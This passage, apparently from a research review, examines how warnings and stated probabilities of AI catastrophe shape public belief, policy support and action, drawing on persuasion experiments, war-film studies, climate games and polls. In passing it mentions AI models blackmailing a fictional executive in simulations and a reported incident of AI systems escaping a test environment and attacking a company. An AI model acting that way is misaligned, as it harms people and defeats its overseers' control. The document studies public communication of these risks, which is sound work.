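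Research on environmental messages roughly fits this. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that narratives raised perceived risk and intention to act, and that video strengthened the effect on perceived risk. Statistics changed attitudes only under some conditions, and their effect was stronger when they were about the reader's own area. Measures of perceived risk in such studies often combine how likely people think a harm is with how bad it feels, so the result doesn't clearly contradict the table.

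Rahmani and colleagues pooled 63 comparisons of narratives with no message and found effects of about 0.3 standard deviations on beliefs, attitudes and intentions, and 0.2 on behaviour. The effects were about as large when researchers measured them after a delay. The 97% climate message changed belief that humans are the main cause of climate change by 0.10. But a film or a radio drama takes far more time than one sentence about scientists, and many of the dramas tried to reduce prejudice, a topic on which narratives work unusually well. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that people choose to watch them.

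Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuade more than statistics when emotional engagement is high. Statistics persuade more when it is low, for example when the threat is mild or falls on other people. Extinction is as severe as a threat can be and would include the listener, which should favour stories. But a listener who regards it as science fiction may be no more engaged than they would be by a mild threat to strangers, so it may be better to start with a number with them.

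All of these meta-analyses have a limitation when applied to AI. In a typical health study, the statistics are counts of real events, such as how many smokers got cancer, and the story is about one of those smokers, so both are evidence about the same risk. AI has never caused human extinction, so there are no past cases to count or describe. A speaker who warns of that risk has to choose between a judgement stated as a number and an invented scenario.

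### Stories that people know to be no evidence

People find it hard to ignore a story even after they learn that it is irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), 1,500 people judged four imaginary companies, again starting from 50%. For two companies they saw only an analyst's verdict that the company was good or bad, and for the other two the verdict came with a short matching story. They knew that each verdict had an even chance of being about a different company. After a first guess, they learned whether the verdict was about the company they were judging, and guessed again.

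Anyone who learns that the information was about another company should go back to exactly 50%. People who had seen only the verdict were about 1 point away from 50% on average, and people who had also read or watched the story were 4.2 points away. For stories, the average was 5.2 points on video and 3.3 points in text, but the additional effect of stories over verdicts alone did not differ significantly between the two formats.

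Musolff and colleagues think that people who read a story picture the company, which brings similar companies to mind and changes their starting point. When people learn that the story is irrelevant, they take back what they concluded from the verdict but not the change in their starting point. Stories with neutral content had no such lasting effect, which supports this explanation. People were also more confident in their guesses after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant verdict, although the guesses were further from the truth. Roughly a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

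A reader who dismisses a detailed AI takeover scenario as fiction may therefore still come away with a higher p(doom). A four-point increase is small for someone who starts at 50% and would be huge for someone who starts at 1%, but the experiment can't show whether people who start that low shift as much.

Detail also distorts how likely a scenario seems. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of happening. Each extra step makes it less probable but may make it easier to picture. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey seem to have been misled by detail when they gave extinction from loss of control a higher chance than extinction from AI in general.

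There is also a good argument for using scenarios. Many people put extinction by AI near zero because they can't see how software could kill anyone. A plausible scenario shows them a way it could happen, so it is rational for them to raise their estimate. A speaker can keep this benefit and limit the distortion by saying that the scenario is one of several and giving a separate probability for the outcome.

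### The Day After

The largest test of a catastrophe scenario took place on 20 November 1983, when the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the Kansas City area. More than 80 million Americans watched it (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986, *Before and after the day after*), and many people expected it to turn the public against the arms race.

Accounts of the influence of the 1983 film *The Day After* usually focus on President Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues that the film, together with other events of that autumn, led Reagan to sharply reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. The diary is good evidence that the film affected Reagan's mood, but much weaker evidence that it affected policy, because we can't know what he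 would have done without the film.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more, and their estimates of its probability had changed. They thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less wish to survive one. They were also less confident that they could help prevent a war, yet more of them intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

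Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the publicity and controversy around it, which reached nearly everyone. That is plausible, but it means non-viewers can't serve as a control group, and researchers can't rule out other causes. The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, so anyone interviewed later had also heard alarming news unrelated to the film. Studies of the September 2026 warnings about AI have the same problem.

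Newspaper reports on opinion polls at the time suggested that the film had made little difference. Schofield and Pavelchak point out that those polls mainly covered government policy. The film could still have changed how people felt about nuclear war, and how often they thought about it, without changing what they wanted the government to do.

Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already declining when the film appeared, according to a University of Chicago master's thesis by Powell, so the film's huge audience did not mean that fear was rising. A large audience is evidence that a subject interests people, and Coxon's 115 million views are evidence of little more than that.

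### Facts about the consequences of nuclear war

Researchers have since run randomized experiments on nuclear warnings. For *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), Ingram polled 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain in January 2023. Half of each sample first answered questions about nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that could follow if burning cities filled the upper atmosphere with soot. They then spent one minute looking at two infographics based on a study which estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people. They also learned that scientists disagree about the scale. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and said which responses they would support.

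| Support for a nuclear strike on Russia | No information | After the infographics |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |

Support fell by about 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points. Ingram describes the results as statistically significant, but a standard comparison of the shares in the table gives p-values of about 0.08 for the United States and 0.15 for Britain. Combining the two countries gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the information probably did lower support a little.

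Ingram's summary leads with a much bigger effect, a fall of a third among people who had voted for the parties then in government. This should be treated with caution because, in the American sample, the number of people who supported retaliation fell by 27 overall and by 30 among Democratic voters, so it did not fall among everyone else. Readers who see only "a third lower" will think the information works far better across the public than it does.

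The infographics gave numbers of deaths, but none gave the chance that a war would happen or that a strike on Russia would start one. The result therefore concerns the size of a harm and is not a basis for predicting the effect of a stated probability. Before they saw the scenario, the informed half also answered questions about how many people would starve, and the questions alone may have made some of them more cautious.

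Two American survey experiments from 2018 come closer to a comparison. The campaign group World BEYOND War describes them in *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*. In one, vivid information about the human and material damage from conventional and nuclear attacks made people less likely to support a nuclear strike. In the other, reading about an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation also lowered support. The two kinds of information were tested in separate experiments, so it is unclear which lowered support more.

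### Headlines about AI catastrophe

The largest experiments on AI warnings used news headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three of them between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in all, mostly Americans. Three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times.

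The researchers wanted to test a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. For the test to work, the doom headlines had to have some effect. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, also in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, or about 3% of the range, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many hypotheses tested.

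Even this rating is only loosely related to p(doom). The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and someone can be sure that AI could cause a catastrophe while thinking it almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added a separate question about what would happen within ten years. The effect sizes they report for catastrophe are for ratings of AI's capability.

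On distraction, the results changed from one experiment to the next:

| Effect of doom headlines on views of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

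Only the fall in perceived impact supports the complaint that headlines about doom distract people from present harms, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. People in every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. I think a few such headlines don't distract people from present harms. These results don't show whether months of them would, or whether journalists and legislators, who have limited time, are more easily distracted than survey participants.

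These headlines were also barely stories, since they named a danger without characters or a sequence of events. The experiments compared seeing them with seeing no headlines, so the results show that warnings in words can raise belief in a risk a little, but not whether a fuller story or a number would raise it more.

### Eight pages of warnings

A longer text had clearer effects on some opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' opinions of it. It made little or no difference. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. The analysis included the 97 readers of the packet who passed a comprehension test.

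The packet contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article on Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive. So readers got arguments, a famous speaker and something close to an incident together.

The readers came away thinking less well of AI's effect on society and with less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues found no clear change in their fear that humans will lose control of AI, and no change in how far they expected AI to replace human workers. But the fear of losing control deserves another look. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading, and the later statements were more extreme, for example that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement would have dropped even if nobody had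 changed their mind. The four groups that read neutral explainers can show by how much:

| Average on a five-point scale | Doomsday readers, before | Doomsday readers, after | Change | Change in the four other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

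Agreement that humans may lose control fell in every group, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers. Compared with the other groups, the packet seems to have raised agreement by between 0.15 and 0.6 points. The comparison is rough, since the explainers were also about AI and may have reassured people. Still, it suggests that the warnings affected all three opinions, and that a simple before-and-after comparison hid the effect on this one.

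None of these questions asked for a probability, and the second survey came straight after the reading, so we don't know whether the readers' p(doom) rose or whether they felt the same a day later.

### An hour with an advocate

The audience at the Harvard book talk gave probabilities, and their mean estimate rose by 6.4 points, about five times the rise in AI Impacts' polls, where people read one short argument. The Harvard audience heard Soares make his case for about 13 minutes. Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked their own questions afterward.

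Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved upward. The average rise was 12 points for people who knew a little about the subject beforehand, 10 for those with moderate knowledge and 3 for those who knew a great deal. People's confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest gain among those who had known least. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. But Musolff and colleagues' participants were also more confident after uninformative stories, so confidence is poor evidence that somebody has learned something.

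The study had no control group, its audience chose to come, it matched only half of the roughly 180 people there, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. The result also can't be attributed to a story alone, because Soares gave an argument, a scenario and a verdict that extinction was likely, and the audience could question all of it. The sceptical half of the conversation may have had an effect too, as two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates.

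### When a warning becomes an incident

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard a warning based first on what AI company leaders had said and then on something that had happened. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July 2026 and again in August. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, so that researchers could see which passages people liked.

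In July, Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, details had emerged of a real incident in which AI systems escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with an account of this incident, and both conservatives and liberals then found catastrophe plausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

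The test can't establish that incidents persuade people whom experts can't reach. Focus groups are small, Engagious gives no number of participants, and participants weren't randomly assigned to a script. The August script also differed in other ways. It included an admission that the risks sounded like Hollywood, which may have made sceptics more receptive, and it replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. The incident had also been in the news between the two rounds.

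If the incident did make the difference, it may have done so as a story, which people picture and remember, or as evidence. A company leader's warning is a judgement about the future, and listeners may suspect that the leader is advertising a powerful product. An escape that has already happened removes one reason to think that AI will always stay where its makers put it. Someone who thought such an escape impossible ought to raise their estimate after hearing of it, however dull the account. The two explanations lead to different advice. If the story mattered, a vivid invented scenario might work as well as a real incident, but if the evidence mattered, it would work much less well. An experiment could separate the two by giving one group a bare factual notice of the incident, another a full account, and a third an equally vivid scenario that they know is invented.

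Participants filled in part of the story from films, citing *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Mission: Impossible*. Engagious did not ask them how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so the tests can't show whether the account raised anyone's estimate.

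## From belief to policy support and action

People who state the probability of a catastrophe usually want their listeners to act, for example by backing a law or paying for prevention, but a listener can accept the number and do neither. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) reports one of the few experiments that changed only the probability of a disaster and then measured what people paid to avoid it.

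### A game with three probabilities

Thirty groups of six students played the game. Each student started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability they had known from the start, which was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the rest.

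Each player's fair share of the target was €20. The table shows how much a player could expect to take home on average and how many groups reached the target.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Player pays €20, group succeeds | Player pays nothing, group falls short | Player pays €20, group falls short | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | €2 | 5 of 10 |
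| 50% | €20 | €20 | €10 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €18 | 0 of 10 |

The results roughly follow the payoffs. At 90%, contributing a fair share in a successful group was worth, on average, five times as much as contributing nothing in a failed one. At 10%, contributing nothing was worth an average of €36, and no group reached the target. At 50%, both choices averaged €20, but the fair share left a sure €20, while contributing nothing left an even chance of €40 or nothing. Most people prefer the sure amount in such a choice, yet nine of the ten groups missed the target. With only ten groups at each probability, the difference between 90% and 10% is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.03), but the difference between 90% and 50% could be (p is about 0.14).

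Half of the groups failed even at 90%, although they came close. The fourth column suggests why. A player who paid a fair share in a group that fell short did worse than one who paid nothing, so paying made sense only if the others paid too. Someone can be fully convinced of a danger and still not contribute because they expect that others won't.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a 10% chance is too small to justify action. Nobody reached the target at 10% because prevention cost each player half of their money. When prevention removes the danger entirely, paying for it is worthwhile on average if

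probability of the loss > cost of prevention ÷ size of the loss

In the game this is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. Few people would expect AI regulation to cost them half of everything they own, and they would lose more than their savings if humanity went extinct. A listener who believes Hubinger's 10% could therefore reasonably support a fairly expensive policy, and one who believes the superforecasters' 0.38% could reasonably support a cheap one.

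The game also told players that reaching the target would make them safe. Real policies only lower a risk, so the comparison that matters is

(probability without the policy − probability with it) × size of the loss > cost

Suppose a listener believes there is a 10% chance of extinction. If a policy would cut it to 2%, they should be willing to sacrifice as much as 8% of what they stand to lose. If the policy would cut it only to 9%, they should sacrifice at most 1%. Speakers hardly ever state the probability with the policy in place. Williams's 70% comes closer than most because it assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. This implies that those measures would lower the chance, but listeners still can't tell by how much. A higher stated probability alone gives people little reason to prefer one policy to another, or to support any policy at all.

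### Not knowing where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when people don't know the amount. The experiment put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip the group bought earned each player €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each player lost about €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges of how many chips they would buy. The instructions did not mention the climate.

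Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss. Others knew only a range for the loss, the threshold or both, and the spin of a wheel set the exact value after they had bought their chips.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss for each player | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
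| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold for disaster ruined cooperation, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not harm it. The reason is how much each player gained from buying one more chip. When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, a player whose group needed their last five would save €5 by not buying them but lose €15. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip past the hundredth cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also got the usual €0.05, but the chip cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would have done best by buying all 200, but each player did better by leaving the €1 chips to the others.

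When the threshold was uncertain and the loss was fixed, players still pledged an average of 15.8 chips each, about 158 per group, but then bought roughly half that many. Their pledges alone, like policy support in a poll, would have made these groups seem more determined than the ones that succeeded.

Even a little uncertainty about the threshold hurts cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg repeated the game with narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. According to the summary in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 80% of groups avoided the loss when the threshold was exactly 150, 40% when it lay between 145 and 155, and none when the range was 140 to 160 or wider.

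Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether better information could restore cooperation in groups that began with a very uncertain threshold. In their version of Milinski's game, played by 240 people, the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The narrower range revived cooperation and made the disaster less likely, though not reliably, while the wider one did not. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people facing an uncertain threshold still contributed more than people facing none, so telling people that a dangerous limit exists does some good even if nobody knows where it is.

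AI developers face much the same problem. From a stated probability, they can know that continuing is dangerous but not which system would be too dangerous to build, and each company can hope that the limit is a little further on. This evidence suggests that governments and companies would find it easier to cooperate around a specific limit, such as a test result at which everyone stops, than around a shared belief in a 10% chance of extinction. The limit would have to be credible, though. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that climate negotiators wanted their limit to come from science because one set by politicians would not be credible.

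Where no such line is available, they recommend changing the incentives. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining in a government's interest even if it cared little about the ozone layer. The experiments behind this advice used students playing for small sums with equal stakes, whereas the real players in AI are unequal and some are not part of the negotiations.

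### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Players in these games had to accept the probability that researchers set, but campaigners have to persuade people first. Campaigners often assume that stronger belief will then lead to policy support and action. The largest test of that assumption is a climate study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tried eleven messages and short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, while a control group read a passage of literature.

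The researchers measured four outcomes. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes, on scales from 0 to 100. They also said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media. They could then do up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for particular combinations of digits, and the researchers paid for one real tree for each page completed.

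| Outcome | Average across countries | Most effective message | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | 85.7 out of 100 | Making climate change feel closer in time, place and social distance | +2.3% |
| Policy support | 72.2 out of 100 | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share | 56.9% | Gloomy facts about the consequences | +12.1% |
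| Trees planted | 5.2 pages out of 8 | None | No gain, and several messages reduced it |

A different message worked best for each outcome. The message that made climate change feel closer increased belief the most but reduced tree planting. The gloomy message increased sharing, which takes one click, the most, but it also reduced tree planting. It lowered policy support among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate, although it made even sceptics more willing to share. A warning can therefore be shared the most and still reduce support among the people who most need convincing. This is another reason not to read much into the number of views for Coxon's post.

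The messages may have harmed tree planting less than the results suggest. Those that reduced it also took the longest, and the task came last in the survey, so some participants had probably run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other messages increased tree planting, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Half of the participants also completed all eight pages of the task, so they could not have done more.

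In every group, people who supported climate policy more strongly also planted more trees. However, the letter to a child raised support and reduced tree planting, so raising support doesn't necessarily produce action. People who care about the climate both support policies and do tedious tasks for it, and a five-minute exercise that moves survey answers by two or three points evidently doesn't make other people care enough to do the same.

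Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest tailoring messages to each audience, and they built an online tool that shows the effects for any subgroup. They report, for example, that a message about scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. The Romanian sample had 411 people spread over twelve groups, or about 34 in each, so a difference of that size could easily be noise. (They do warn users to check the sample sizes.)

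Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what happens between belief and action in a later American tournament, reported in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*. They randomly assigned 7,624 adults to one of 17 short exercises or a control group, then asked how much good actions such as flying less or volunteering would do if many people took them, and whether participants intended to do more of them.

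Thirteen of the exercises convinced people that the actions would do more good, but only six made people intend to do more. Information about carbon footprints raised the perceived benefit but did not change intentions. The exercise with the largest effect on intentions asked people to imagine living through a future disaster that climate action could have prevented, and it did not change the perceived benefit. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about the benefit of actions may be neither necessary nor sufficient for motivating people to act.

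That conclusion is about beliefs in what works, whereas a p(doom) is a belief about how likely the harm is. In the tournament, two exercises raised people's perception of the risk, and both also raised their intentions to act. The other four that raised intentions did so without a comparable rise in perceived risk, for instance by having people plan how to carry out one action or list the personal benefits. Raising perceived risk seems to be one of several ways to make people want to act. The tournament measured what people said they would do, so even the successful exercises might not increase action in a test like the tree-planting task.

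Neither tournament varied a stated probability, but their results agree with those of two experiments that tested numerical messages. The 97% message about scientists substantially changed people's perception of the consensus but barely changed their support for public action. In the study of job-threatening AI, one of the forecasts raised worry but barely changed support for helping displaced workers.

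### Support for safeguards among people who aren't worried

Support for AI safety policies is already much more common than concern about AI. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of these, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Only 56% said they were more concerned than excited about AI.

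Even if every concerned voter wanted the off switch, about two-thirds of unconcerned voters, or 30% of all voters, must have wanted it too. Voters under 35 were the least worried age group, with 41% concerned, but 74% wanted the switch, so at least a third of them supported it without being concerned.

Comparing support for an off switch with belief in extinction is rougher because it requires a second poll. A week earlier, 27% of registered voters surveyed by The Argument thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. If the same share of the voters AI Policy Institute polled thought so, then at least two-thirds of those who want an off switch don't think extinction is likely. Participants in Engagious's dial tests likewise backed specific safeguards whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

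The break-even rule from the climate game explains why this is reasonable. An off switch seems to have no downside for voters, so even a small chance of needing it is enough to justify supporting it, just as people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. So high support for a safeguard can't show that the public thinks catastrophe is highly probable, and advocates of such safeguards don't need the public to think so.

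Some of the support is probably weaker than it looks, however. Agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort, and these statements offered no alternative. 84% agreed with one statement, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. But the statement combined a belief with a policy, so it is unclear which one people were agreeing with.

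AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, partly to find out whether support depended on the wording. Support ranged from 59% to 78%:

| Question | Support for oversight | Alternative or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
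| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Federal testing for national security | 59% | 23% |

A majority backed oversight every time, which is good evidence that the majority is real. The 19-point range is harder to interpret because the questions differ in policy as well as wording. The wording of the options also contributed to the top result. The standards explicitly included guardrails against bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the alternative left users responsible for any illegal activity.

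Support for a policy can depend as much on the alternative offered as on the policy itself. When the alternative was a data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57% of voters preferred a ban on local data centres. When the alternative was a data centre with guardrails, support for the identically worded ban dropped to 38%. Similarly, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards. Campaigners could therefore accurately quote the 63% as support for stopping AI development, and lobbyists could accurately quote the 21% from the same survey as evidence that the public wants it to continue.

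The AI Policy Institute set most options against their strongest objection, so these majorities already allow for some counterarguments. But a choice between two options can't show how high a price voters would accept. An experiment that varied both the stated probability of catastrophe and the price of a policy would show whether people accept a higher price when they hear 10% than when they hear 1%. Support for a free off switch might stay at 80% whatever the stated probability, and a researcher could then wrongly conclude that people ignore the number.

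### Extinction as a reason to act

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded from a ranking test in October 2025 that extinction is the worst reason for campaigners to give when they want people to act in support of safeguards. The test covered six themes, with three messages for each. Jobs and children ranked highest, weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

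Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the test gives a fairly precise ranking of the eighteen sentences. It is much less reliable as a ranking of themes. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score from about average. The test also included only three sentences about extinction, so it doesn't show how well the best possible sentence on that theme would do.

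Such a test ranks messages by appeal but doesn't measure whether they change anyone's views. Respondents also had to call one message in every set the least motivating, so some messages had to score low even if all of them were motivating. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups also suggest that a message can appeal to people without leading them to act. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to those jobs with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. So the top theme may produce less action than its score suggests.

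The authors work for organisations with a stake in the answer, including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and wanted to find ways to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. But they take extinction seriously, so they probably didn't want this result. They admit that their explanations for it, such as people's unwillingness to think about death, come from other fields and that nobody has tested them directly on warnings about AI.

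Another survey from the same month points the other way. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) asked 2,000 American adults to rate possible reasons not to develop advanced AI. The reasons with the most support were about extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it too has an interest in the result. The two results are compatible, because people can consider extinction an excellent reason not to build something without being moved by it to write to a representative this week.

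The Future of Life Institute survey shows how easily a question about belief can include the policy. Two-thirds of respondents gave at least a 61% chance that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. That condition encourages people to say that safeguards are needed, and "significant harm" covers much more than extinction. The gap between this figure and The Argument's 27% therefore reflects the wording more than any difference between the two publics. The institute also reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, more than the 57% to 61% who backed the six-month pause in YouGov's small 2023 experiment.

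Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children, and to rely on the resulting laws to protect against catastrophe too. They point out that a scandal over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, and that regulators could later apply those tools to more dangerous systems. Americans hardly searched for "AI regulation" until stories about such suicides appeared in August 2025.

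The plan's weakness, which Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, is that legislators may settle for weaker policies. Age checks on chatbots would satisfy many worried parents but do nothing about a system that escapes its developers' control. Support that doesn't depend on believing in catastrophe is easier to get, but it may go to policies that do little to prevent one.

### Why AI still ranks low

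The Argument's poll is a sharper test of whether people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction make it a priority. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, 6% named AI among their top two issues, and only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because the poll's percentages are small and rounded, the true share among those who thought extinction likely could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, almost nine in ten of them did not name AI among their top two issues.

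One explanation is that people don't really believe catastrophe is likely. A respondent who ticks "likely" in an online poll may be expressing general dislike of AI, and would presumably live differently if they truly expected to die from it. Another is that they believe it but can't see what a vote would change, in which case a higher probability would not raise AI's priority. The Argument's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. As evidence, its staff point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI.

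The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. Respondents could choose only two issues, and someone who chose rent and medical bills can still care about extinction. Questions that ask about one issue at a time give the opposite impression. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but they didn't have to rank AI above other issues.

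The warnings of September 2026 also did not push AI to the top of voters' concerns. Just before the November midterm elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported on an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Earlier in the year, Gizmodo reported on polling in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other.

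Issue priority affects whether policy support has any consequences. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that when the public cares little about an issue, officials and interest groups mostly decide the outcome. If only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, a legislator risks few votes by ignoring the 86% who want an off switch.

The analysts at The Argument expect AI's importance to voters to change suddenly, if it changes at all. They compare AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that Americans opposed overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationwide, but did not show how badly overturning it would hurt Republicans. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the AI poll there, worries that it would take a crisis to make the issue matter to voters.

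## When warnings produce fear, fatalism or numbness

Most voters who think AI is likely to end humanity still don't treat it as a top issue. Perhaps the warnings frightened them into avoiding the subject, convinced them that nothing can be done, or described a loss too large to feel. These explanations are easy to confuse because in each one the person does nothing, but they differ in what the person believes and feels.

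| | Avoidance out of fear | Fatalism | Numbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the harm is likely | Denied or pushed out of mind | High | Can be high |
| Feeling | Strong | Strong or weak | Weak for the size of the loss |
| Reason for doing nothing | Thinking about it is unbearable | Action seems pointless | The loss doesn't feel as large as it is |

### When fear leads to action and when to avoidance

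The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential account of fear in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Witte developed it because older theories explained why scarier messages often persuade more people but not why they sometimes backfire. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied the account to the hazards that scientists and officials warn about.

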